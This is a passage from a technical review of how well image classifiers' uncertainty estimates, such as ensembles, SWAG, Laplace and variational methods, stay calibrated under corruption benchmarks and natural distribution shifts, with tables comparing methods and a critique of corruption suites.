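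| Laplace | 0.074 (4) | 0.120 (4) | 0.203 (4) | 0.053 (2) | 0.449 (6) | 0.099 (3) |
| Variational inference | 0.083 (6) | 0.154 (6) | 0.268 (6) | 0.097 (3) | 0.293 (2) | 0.045 (1) |

The deep ensemble is the only method that ranks first or second in every column. SWAG has the lowest ECE under the strongest corruption but the highest on RxRx1, where the images come from new laboratory batches. Variational inference ranks last at every corruption severity but in the top three on all the natural-shift datasets. The Laplace approximation is the best-calibrated single network on iWildCam, but it is overconfident on RxRx1 and badly so on FMoW.

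The Kendall coefficients between the ranking of methods at severity 5 and their ranking on each natural set are 0.20 for iWildCam, 0.20 for FMoW and −0.47 for RxRx1. Without the ensemble, they fall to 0, 0 and −0.80, so nearly all the agreement comes from the ensemble. These values are rough, because random rankings of only six methods give coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The natural sets agree only partly with one another, with coefficients of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.07 for the three pairs, so no single corruption ranking could have matched all of them.

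The RxRx1 ranking is misleading because some methods classified very few images correctly. Variational inference had the lowest ECE in the table but an accuracy of only 3.8%, compared with 12.2% for the ensemble and 8.3% for the ordinary network. Another variational method, iVON, had an accuracy of 0.3%, and its ECE of 0.009 was low only because it had little confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong. Its negative log-likelihood was 7.21, which is worse than the 7.04 from giving all 1,139 treatments the same probability.

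By negative log-likelihood, which also reflects accuracy, the deep ensemble ranks first of the six methods on all three natural sets and a close second to SWAG at severity 5. All six rank in the same order on iWildCam and FMoW, and the coefficient of agreement between that order and the one at severity 5 is 0.60. A developer who wants good probabilities overall could therefore learn more from the corruption test than one who looks only at ECE, but the coefficient for RxRx1 is still negative, at −0.20.

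### When an ensemble becomes underconfident

Ensembles usually improve calibration because single networks are usually overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues also built an ensemble from each Bayesian method, so we can compare the confidence gap before and after ensembling, where a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5: single → ensemble | iWildCam: single → ensemble | FMoW: single → ensemble |
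|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | +0.217 → +0.075 | +0.140 → +0.015 | +0.353 → +0.128 |
| Dropout | +0.141 → +0.069 | +0.138 → +0.008 | +0.349 → +0.122 |
| SWAG | +0.012 → −0.082 | +0.117 → +0.033 | +0.327 → +0.124 |
| Laplace | +0.203 → +0.072 | +0.052 → −0.046 | +0.449 → −0.020 |
| Variational inference | +0.268 → +0.114 | +0.093 → +0.012 | +0.293 → +0.102 |

Ensembling lowered the gap in all 15 cases, which is the part of the result that carries over most reliably. But a lower gap improves calibration only if the network was overconfident enough to begin with. SWAG was already well calibrated at severity 5, and ensembling raised its ECE from 0.018 to 0.082. Ensembling also worsened SWAG's calibration on clean images and at the two milder severities, but greatly improved it on all three natural sets. A developer who used CIFAR-10-C to decide whether SWAG needed an ensemble would have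 made the wrong choice for the new cameras.

The ranking of single networks doesn't predict which ensemble will be best. On FMoW, the Laplace approximation was the worst calibrated of the six methods as a single network, but its ensemble had the lowest ECE of any, at 0.059. That ensemble was also the least accurate of the ensembles and had the worst negative log-likelihood.

A team that knows how overconfident or underconfident a network is can predict the effect of ensembling better than it can from a ranking. It can also adjust the members' confidence before averaging their predictions. On shifted data, Roschewitz and colleagues got lower ECE by fitting a temperature for each member before averaging than by fitting one afterwards.

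Ensembling language models brought almost no improvement in the same study. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, the ECE for the group with the lowest accuracy was 0.353 for a single network and 0.349 for an ensemble. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended up with nearly the same solution because they started from the same pretrained network. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layer different, and they improved a lot.

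### Differences between the two sets of experiments

The columns of the first table differ in more than whether the images were corrupted or natural. Seligmann and colleagues trained 20-layer networks from scratch for CIFAR-10, but for the three WILDS tasks they fine-tuned larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. They sampled the weights 50 times for each CIFAR-10 prediction and 10 times for each WILDS prediction. They also applied variational inference to the whole network on CIFAR-10 but only to the last layer on WILDS.

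That last difference might explain why variational inference rose from last place. The 2019 results give some reason to doubt this, since last-layer variational inference was slightly worse calibrated than an ordinary network on both corruption suites. But those networks were trained from scratch, so the effect of pretraining is still unknown.

On RxRx1, raising the number of draws from 10 to 100 lowered the ECE of the Laplace approximation from 0.099 to 0.037, which would move it from third place to first. Its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 6.1%. On FMoW, the same change made almost no difference.

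PovertyMap provides a partial check, because its networks were trained from scratch and its shift is natural. The task is to predict a wealth value, so the calibration measure compares an interval's stated confidence with how often the true value falls inside it. The deep ensemble again did best of the six methods, with a calibration error of 0.283, followed by dropout at 0.316 and variational inference at 0.333. SWAG, the Laplace approximation and the ordinary network were nearly tied, with errors from 0.382 to 0.387. SWAG's good result on CIFAR-10-C therefore didn't carry over here either, and fine-tuning can't be the reason.

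Several methods outside the table beat the deep ensemble on PovertyMap. Ensembles of Laplace, dropout and SWAG networks did slightly better, with errors of 0.265, 0.271 and 0.280. iVON had an error of 0.236, but its wealth estimates were much less accurate. The lowest error, 0.212, came from a variational method that learns several alternative values for parts of the network. SVGD, which trains several networks together and pushes them apart, had an error of 0.255. Like an ensemble, these last two methods can cover more than one solution. But on iWildCam, SVGD was slightly worse calibrated than a single ordinary network, perhaps because the pushing moved its networks away from good pretrained weights. (Camelyon17 is absent from this comparison because a normalization problem caused much of the loss of performance there.)

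### Conflicting results for the Laplace approximation

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, also tested both kinds of shift, and their results are much more favourable to the Laplace approximation. They usually apply it only to the last layer. This gives each raw score an average $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ instead of a single value. For two classes, the probability is then approximately

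$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a raw score into a probability. A score of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 4, the square root is 1.60 and the probability falls to 0.87. The square root works like a temperature that differs from picture to picture, and it can never be below 1. In the two-class case the method can therefore lower an ordinary network's confidence but not raise it.

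On corrupted CIFAR-10, Daxberger and colleagues compared two versions of the Laplace approximation with ensembles of five networks, variational inference, SWAG and a sampling method. The version they had selected for robustness to shift did best under corruption, but its calibration on clean images was slightly worse. On WILDS, the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and about as good as temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on shifted data.

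The method's good result appears to carry over, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The WILDS comparison leaves out variational inference and SWAG, and its Laplace approximation uses different settings from the winner on CIFAR-10. Unlike the usual deep ensembles, its ensembles combine networks that other researchers had trained in different ways, some with techniques meant to help under shift. Their accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that of a single network.

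The two studies disagree on FMoW. Daxberger and colleagues found the Laplace approximation clearly better than an ordinary network, but it came last in the later study by Seligmann and colleagues. Seligmann and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the earlier team started from networks already trained on FMoW. The earlier team also used 10,000 draws, while the later team used 10. The number of draws doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because using 1,000 raised the later team's accuracy in the worst region only from about 0.21 to 0.24, still below the 0.31 of an ordinary network. Both studies tested the same type of shift, so how a team implements the Laplace approximation can matter as much as the images it is tested on.

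### Why Bayesian averaging can fail on corrupted images

A closer approximation to the posterior is not always better under shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al., 2021) explains why, using inputs that never vary in the training data. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are almost always black and so have a value of zero.

Suppose a network multiplies each pixel $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. If $x_j$ is zero in every training picture, the data contain no information about $w_j$. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes $w_j$ to zero. The posterior for $w_j$, by contrast, stays as wide as the assumption made before training. If that assumption was a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\alpha$, every draw contains a random value for $w_j$. This does no harm while the pixel stays black.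 Once a corruption adds noise, the sum changes by a random amount with variance

$$\alpha^2 \sum_{j} x_j^2,$$

where the sum runs over the pixels that used to be black. With 100 such pixels, noise values of 0.3 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the variance is 2.25 and the standard deviation 1.5. The ordinary network ignores these pixels, while the draws of the Bayesian one react to them at random. Later layers pass the disturbance on and can change the predicted class. The same happens with any fixed combination of pixels that stays constant during training.

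This argument is mainly about accuracy, and calibration need not suffer in the same way. Seligmann and colleagues include results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of sampling from the posterior that is exact in principle but requires a great deal of computation. They used samples from earlier work by Izmailov and others on CIFAR-10.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
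| Accuracy, ordinary network | 0.925 | 0.872 | 0.805 | 0.689 |
| Accuracy, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.903 | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.592 |
| Confidence gap, ordinary network | +0.045 | +0.080 | +0.128 | +0.217 |
| Confidence gap, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | −0.068 | −0.064 | −0.017 | +0.054 |

The sampled networks lost 31 percentage points of accuracy and the ordinary network 24, as expected from the argument. But the sampled networks stayed far better calibrated. They started out underconfident, and their gap also rose less, by 0.12 instead of 0.17. On corrupted images, the ordinary network is the better choice for accuracy and the Bayesian average for calibration.

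A method's closeness to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples also did not determine its calibration. At severity 5, SWAG and dropout were equally far from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions, but SWAG's ECE was 0.018 and dropout's was 0.141. The samples themselves are in some doubt, because separate runs disagree more than they should if each had covered the whole posterior.

The mechanism should matter under natural shift when the shift changes something that was constant in training. Retina scans usually have black corners, and a new device that leaves light or printed marks there would disturb predictions through the sampled weights much as noise does. An unfamiliar stain could do the same if it produced colours that never varied in the training slides. A change in the mix of patients or animals may not, because the new pictures may vary only in ways that the training pictures already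 did. A Bayesian last layer receives features from the rest of the network instead of pixels, so the shift would have to activate features that were constant in training. Seligmann and colleagues had Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples only for CIFAR-10, so their WILDS results can't show whether the mechanism matters under natural shift.

### Medical images and the Shifts tasks

Evidence from digital pathology also supports ensembles. In *Can You Trust Predictive Uncertainty Under Real Dataset Shifts in Digital Pathology?*, Thagaard and colleagues (2020) compared several methods for detecting cancer in lymph node tissue. Deep ensembles best maintained their accuracy and calibration under the kinds of shift that occur in clinics. However, the methods did not detect every shift, and Thagaard and colleagues advise clinics to monitor incoming images as well.

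The retina benchmark by Band and colleagues covers several Bayesian methods and ensembles built from them. Its referral scores depend only on how a model orders the scans, so they cannot be used to check a ranking of methods by ECE.

The evidence from *Shifts* (2021) is also indirect, since none of its tasks is image classification. In the weather task, the ensemble that Lakara and colleagues tested had a lower calibration error than a single model and a smaller retention-curve area (1.27 versus 1.89). Competition entries add little to a comparison of methods because, as Seligmann and colleagues point out, teams tune and modify them heavily for one task.

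More recent work raises the question of which networks to combine. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers on top of large networks pretrained on tissue images, leaving the pretrained networks unchanged. An ordinary ensemble in this setting uses one pretrained network with several classifiers, so all its members use the same image features.

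On familiar prostate slides, such an ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 0.538, compared with 0.563 for dropout and 0.580 for a single classifier. On one set of breast cancer slides, the ensemble did no better than a single classifier (0.603 against 0.602), and dropout did worse (0.686). Averaging classifiers built on five different pretrained networks gave 0.542 on the same slides. The more varied members may explain this improvement, but it could also be chance, because results varied by about 0.1 between training runs.

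Tchokponhoue and colleagues also trained on one collection of breast cancer slides and tested on another. A version of their method, which trains classifiers on the five networks to agree with one another, separated correct from incorrect predictions better than dropout or an ordinary ensemble. This result does not show whether the varied ensemble's confidence would match its accuracy on the new slides.

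## Why software corruptions may misrepresent deployment

Ranking reversals such as SWAG's may come from the particular networks and settings, but there is also a general argument that corruption suites are a poor model of deployment. It has four premises:

1. Corruptions leave the class mix unchanged, while deployment often changes it.
2. Corruptions mostly remove detail, while natural shifts can also supply misleading evidence.
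3. Networks may have trained on altered pictures that resemble the test corruptions.
4. The severity levels and the equal weighting of corruption types are arbitrary.

Many of the experiments behind these premises measured only accuracy, so they do not all apply to calibration.

### The class mix stays fixed

Noise and blur never change how many scans in a test set show a disease, but a move to a new clinic may. In the screening example given earlier for label shift, one feature is four times as common in diseased scans as in healthy ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for a scan with that feature:

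$$\frac{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{feature})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{feature})} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{healthy})}.$$

When half of the scans show the disease, the prior odds are 1, the odds given the scan are 4 to 1, and the model's output of 0.8 is correct. At a prevalence of 10%, the prior odds are 1/9, so the odds given the scan fall to 4/9. The probability of disease is then 4/13, or about 0.31, but the model still outputs 0.8.

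To extend the example to a whole test set, suppose 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones have the feature. When the feature is absent, the model predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.8.

| Out of 1,000 scans | 50% diseased | 10% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present, diseased | 400 | 80 |
| Feature present, healthy | 100 | 180 |
| Accuracy of "disease" predictions | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Feature absent, healthy | 400 | 720 |
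| Feature absent, diseased | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy of "healthy" predictions | 0.80 | 0.97 |

At the lower prevalence, the model is overconfident by 0.49 when it predicts disease and underconfident by 0.17 when it predicts health. Its ECE is still zero in both columns, because every prediction has a confidence of 0.8 and 800 of the 1,000 are right. An evaluator who looked only at ECE could therefore miss the problem even on a natural test set with the new prevalence. Checking each predicted class separately, as Gupta and Ramdas propose, would reveal it.

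A tester can, however, change the class mix without collecting new scans. Keeping all 500 healthy scans and 56 of the 500 diseased ones gives a prevalence of about 10%, and the tester can then add noise or blur. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can also use Bayes' rule to correct the model's probabilities, lowering the probability for scans with the feature from 0.8 to 0.31. But this correction works only if diseased and healthy scans each look the same as before, and they may not if a new clinic uses different scanners.

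A fixed class mix is useful for some purposes. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) presents ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C as useful because they change the image and keep the task the same, so any change in calibration must come from the images. The fixed class mix therefore shows that the standard suites leave out an important kind of shift, but not that they misrepresent the kind they include.

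### Missing detail and misleading evidence

A blurred picture contains less evidence for every class, so there is some reason to expect a network to become less confident. An unfamiliar background behind a bird may instead provide strong evidence for the wrong class. In an invented example, a network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by adding up evidence from the bird's shape and the background. A positive total favours "waterbird", and the function $\sigma$ from the two-class case turns the total into a probability.

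| Picture of a waterbird | Shape | Background | Total | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water, sharp | 1 | 3 | 4 | waterbird | 0.98 |
| On water, badly blurred | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | waterbird | 0.73 |
| On land, sharp | 1 | −3 | −2 | landbird | 0.88 |

If this contrast is typical, confidence should follow accuracy more closely under corruption than under natural shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of this, although its aim was to estimate the accuracy of 12 ImageNet networks on new pictures without labels. The simplest estimate is a network's mean confidence, and the error of that estimate is by definition the size of the confidence gap.

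Their own method predicts the loss of accuracy from the fall in mean confidence between clean and new pictures. They fitted a straight line to this relationship on one group of corruptions, then applied it to other corruptions and to natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and video frames.

| Test sets | Mean loss of accuracy | Mean size of confidence gap | Mean error of the fitted line |
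|---|---|---|---|
| Other corruptions | 0.33 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Natural shifts | 0.23 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.87 | 0.476 | 0.389 |

The natural shifts reduced accuracy less than the corruptions did but left a slightly larger calibration gap. The gap was 0.40 times the loss of accuracy under natural shift and 0.23 times under corruption. This is modest evidence, because the uncertainty ranges of the two gaps overlap and the gaps include any miscalibration on clean images. But it agrees with *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, where confidence also fell less under natural shift for the same loss of accuracy.

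The fitted line is evidence against this concern. Assuming that accuracy falls as much as confidence gives a mean error of 0.072 on the natural sets, while the line fitted on corruptions gives 0.050. Corruptions were therefore useful for estimating how much less confidence falls than accuracy on natural images. The correction worked less well in absolute terms on drawings and other renditions than on ordinary photographs, and it left a large error on ImageNet-A.

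Other measures of shift predicted accuracy poorly when carried over from corruptions to natural shifts. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares a network's internal features on the clean and new pictures. On other corruptions, it predicted accuracy as well as the fall in confidence did, with an error of 0.039. On the natural sets, it did worse than mean confidence. Testing only on corruptions would have given no reason to prefer the fall in confidence to the Fréchet distance.

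Yu and colleagues examined a wider range of shifts in ODP-Bench, using 1,444 trained networks and ten methods for predicting performance without labels. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold on clean images and estimates accuracy as the share of new predictions above it. The next table gives Spearman's coefficient between the networks' estimated and true accuracies on each test set.

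| Test set | What changes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | software corruption | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-C | software corruption | 0.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | software corruption | 0.62 |
| ImageNetV2 | repeated collection | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | background, such as grass, rock or water | 0.97 |
| FMoW | year and region | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic medium | 0.74 |
| iWildCam | camera | 0.67 |
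| Terra Incognita | camera | 0.37 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | background that points to the wrong class | 0.22 |
| CheXpert | patient group | 0.05 |

The difference between synthetic corruptions and natural shifts is less clear in Yu and colleagues' results than in their conclusion that current methods work on the first but generally fail on the second. By their standard, a coefficient above 0.7, four of the ten methods worked on ImageNet-C, which is synthetic, while five worked on ImageNetV2 and five on ObjectNet, which are natural. Nine worked on the synthetic CIFAR-10-C, and nine on the natural NICO++.

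The results for NICO++ and Waterbirds also show that the premise is too broad. Both datasets change the background, but in Waterbirds the training pictures link the background to the class, and the test set contains only waterbirds on land. Confidence is unreliable when a network has learned such a link and the test pictures break it, but not necessarily when the background is merely unfamiliar.

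The Waterbirds test set also has only one true class, so the class mix has changed too. This is probably not the main problem, because when Yu and colleagues applied the method to each class of PACS separately, the coefficients were between 0.74 and 0.88. They attribute the failure to the misleading link. The evidence is mixed, though, because the networks' fall in mean confidence still had a coefficient of 0.83 with accuracy on Waterbirds.

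These coefficients measure how well confidence ranks networks by accuracy, not how closely it matches their accuracy. Networks that are all overconfident by 0.20 could still have a coefficient of 1. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that the best predictors of accuracy rankings combine confidence with how widely predictions spread over the classes. But one of these, the nuclear norm, had a coefficient of only 0.26 on ImageNetV2 in ODP-Bench.

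Corruptions can also add false evidence. The frost corruption overlays real pictures of ice crystals on the image, and noise can look like texture. The Waterbirds dataset is itself partly synthetic, which shows that software can place objects on misleading backgrounds as well as damage pictures. So the premise counts more against the standard list of 15 corruptions than against testing with altered images in general.

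### Training on pictures that resemble the test

Many networks train on altered copies of their training pictures, a practice called augmentation. Researchers usually exclude the test corruptions from these alterations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that the remaining alterations can still prepare a network for those corruptions. Networks they trained on shifted and overlaid copies of pictures, without any motion blur, did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network, probably because several overlaid, shifted copies look blurred. Training on changes of colour brought no such gain.

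To measure resemblance, they used the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. For an alteration $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change it causes in these features. The distance between a set of training alterations $A$ and a test corruption $C$ is

$$d(A, C) = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(C) \bigr\rVert,$$

where $\bar{f}(C)$ is the average over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar training pictures are enough. In one experiment, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained such noise.

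In one experiment, researchers trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Error was generally lower when the training alterations were closer to the test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the Spearman correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6.

Next they built an alternative suite, ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same average error on both suites. The new types include sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks with different augmentations.

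| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by automatic search) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment (alterations inside an image-processing network) | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

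Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, about 9 percentage points ahead of ordinary training. On the new suite, Patch Gaussian's advantage shrank to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. Five strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new suite, so the smaller gains were not simply due to harder corruptions. The same method still came first on both suites, so the resemblance between the training augmentations and ImageNet-C's corruptions inflated the gains more than it changed the ranking.

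Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the four extra ImageNet-C corruption types for validation. Mintun and colleagues point out that these resemble the main types, so a method tuned on them may still fit the main test too closely.

All of these results concern error rates. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also reports calibration, for ResNet-50 networks trained further with various augmentations. The PixMix method blends training images with fractals and with patterns that strongly activate parts of a network. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly, and Cutout hides part of an image.

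Their measure is root-mean-square calibration error. Like ECE, it compares confidence with accuracy in groups of predictions, but it squares the differences before averaging and then takes the square root, so large differences count for more. Ranks are in brackets.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.056 (6) | 0.120 (8) | 0.207 (8) | 0.197 (6) |
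| Cutout | 0.038 (3) | 0.111 (7) | 0.171 (7) | 0.146 (4) |
| Mixup | 0.058 (7) | 0.073 (3) | 0.132 (2) | 0.446 (8) |
| CutMix | 0.062 (8) | 0.091 (5) | 0.153 (6) | 0.435 (7) |
| AutoAugment | 0.036 (1=) | 0.080 (4) | 0.143 (4) | 0.126 (2) |
| AugMix | 0.045 (5) | 0.092 (6) | 0.150 (5) | 0.132 (3) |
| Stylised pictures | 0.042 (4) | 0.065 (2) | 0.140 (3) | 0.162 (5) |
| PixMix | 0.036 (1=) | 0.063 (1) | 0.058 (1) | 0.110 (1) |

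AugMix and PixMix improved calibration on every test. AugMix reduced calibration error by 23% on ImageNet-C and 33% on ImageNet-R, and PixMix reduced it by 48% and 44%. These gains can't come only from the training pictures resembling ImageNet-C, because they also appear on ImageNet-R. AugMix lowered the classification error rate on ImageNet-R only from 63.8% to 61.7%, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain its calibration gain there.

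The full ranking on ImageNet-C carried over badly to ImageNet-R. Kendall's coefficient is 0.86 between the two corruption suites but only 0.21 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The standard clean test set was a better guide here, with a coefficient of 0.75 against ImageNet-R. Much of the difference comes from Mixup and CutMix. Without them, the coefficients with ImageNet-R are 0.60 for ImageNet-C and 0.67 for clean images.

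Mixup's reversal may not be general. *RegMixup* (2022) reports an ECE of 0.121 for Mixup on ImageNet-R, while *PixMix* reports a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.446. The different measures can't explain the whole gap, because with the same groups of predictions, root-mean-square calibration error can't exceed the square root of ECE, which is about 0.35 here. Differences in training, or in the treatment of the 800 classes that ImageNet-R lacks, may explain the rest.

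Augmentation can also change how well a corruption test predicts the effects of natural shift. In the experiments by Guillory and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 0.37 of accuracy on corruptions and 0.25 on natural sets. A network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment lost 0.20 on each. The line fitted on corruptions improved estimates much less for networks trained with AugMix, and not at all for the one trained with both methods. Corruption results are therefore hardest to interpret for networks trained specifically to resist corruption.

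### Arbitrary severities and weights

An average over corruption types weights every type equally, however common it is in deployment. Suppose two networks have these invented ECEs.

| Network | Noise | Blur | Fog | Equal weights | 10% noise, 60% blur, 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| N | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

M has the lower average with equal weights, but N does for a camera that mostly produces blurred pictures. Adding a second blur type to the suite also changes the order, even if each network has the same ECE on it as on the first. The averages are then 0.11 for M and 0.10 for N, although the networks have not changed.

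The choice of severity can also change the ranking. If stronger blur raised M's ECE to 0.20 and N's to 0.10, the equally weighted averages would be 0.120 and 0.117. N would again come first, but only because the tester chose a higher setting for one corruption.

Real results also depend on which corruptions are selected. Lehmann and colleagues found a different best-calibrated model under cloud than under motion blur. When Mintun and colleagues removed two of the ten corruption types from their suite, the advantage of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian over ordinary training fell to 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Suites matched for accuracy can still produce different calibration errors. The severities in ImageNet-C-bar were set to produce about the same error rate as ImageNet-C, but the ordinary network in *PixMix* had a calibration error of 0.207 on ImageNet-C-bar and 0.120 on ImageNet-C.

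Equal weights also count poor imitations of real conditions as much as good ones. In the street-scene tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, the correlation between performance on synthetic and real snow was 0.867, compared with 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The tests used severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for the task. That is a sensible way to separate networks, but it isn't based on how thick fog usually is.

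A tester can answer much of this objection by publishing the confidence gap and ECE for every type and severity of corruption. Users can then apply their own weights. If one network is better calibrated on every type at every severity, it will rank first under any weights. To choose between networks M and N, the user needs to know how often each kind of damage occurs, which a sample of unlabelled pictures from the new camera may be enough to estimate.

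Averages over corruptions can still be informative. Average performance on all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in real bad weather, and performance on each network's worst corruption correlated slightly more strongly. Both figures are for segmentation performance, so they do not show which summary is better for calibration.

### What corruptions do well

Testing on a corruption suite is easier than testing on new images because the labels already exist and the work is mainly computation. Testing at a new hospital, for example, requires scans, permission to use them and experts to label them.

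Because each damaged picture has an undamaged original, a comparison needs fewer pictures. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. With two separate samples of 2,000 pictures, the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{2000}} = 0.014.$$

With 2,000 pairs, suppose 12% of the predictions change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The standard error is then

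$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.02 - 0.10^2}{2000}} = 0.008.$$

Separate samples would need to be almost three times as large to be equally precise. Pairing also lets a researcher find the images on which a network became wrong but no less confident.

Controlling the severity of a corruption helps to identify the causes of errors. A hospital can increase the noise step by step until the error rate among accepted predictions exceeds its limit. But if a network does badly at a new clinic, the scanner, the patients and the labelling may all have contributed. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) points to ImageNet-ES and ES Diverse as an intermediate option. These two test sets vary the physical conditions of image capture in a controlled way.

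An experiment with training data suggests that noise, blur and compression are also common in ordinary photographs. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on real pictures with networks trained on computer-generated ones. Under shot noise, a ResNet-50 trained on real pictures kept 70% of its clean accuracy, while its counterpart trained on generated pictures kept 12%. According to the paper, this is because real datasets already contain such damage and generated pictures do not. A corruption test may therefore imitate deployment quite well for a camera with a weak sensor or a moving mount.

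A corruption suite can be useful without imitating deployment in every respect. In experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, ECE on corrupted images predicted ECE under natural shift better than ECE on clean images did, despite all four problems.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shift

If the usual selection of corruptions is arbitrary, a better selection might predict natural results more reliably. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) started with 40 candidate corruptions and examined which ones test nearly the same ability. They considered two corruptions to overlap if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other.

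To measure this, they trained one network on each corruption and another on clean pictures only. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. With $m_1$ trained on $c_1$, $m_2$ trained on $c_2$, and $s$ trained on clean pictures, the overlap is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

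For example, suppose the clean-trained network keeps 50% of its accuracy under motion blur. Training on motion blur raises this to 90%, and training on defocus blur raises it to 80%, which is 75% (0.30/0.40) of the possible gain. If training on motion blur provides 65% of the possible gain under defocus blur, the overlap is 0.70.

Grouping corruptions with similar overlaps produced six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is mixed. To check these categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet networks lost under each corruption. On average, the losses correlated at 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and at 0.10 between corruptions in different categories.

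They then drew 1,000 random suites for each of several designs and correlated the networks' accuracy loss on each suite with their loss on five natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

| Natural test set | Two categories, three types each | Six categories, one type each | Six categories, three types each | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
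| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Suites of six corruption types predicted results under natural shifts better when the types came from more categories. Adding more types per category also helped. For suites of 12 types, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 with two types per category to 0.680 in the most uneven suites. These findings support the objection to averaging whatever corruption types a suite happens to include.

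The balanced suites improve on ImageNet-C only slightly on average. They were better for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, slightly worse for ObjectNet and clearly worse for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues could not explain the ImageNetV2 result. They used the same 21 networks and five natural datasets to study all three design rules, so the gain may be smaller on new networks and datasets.

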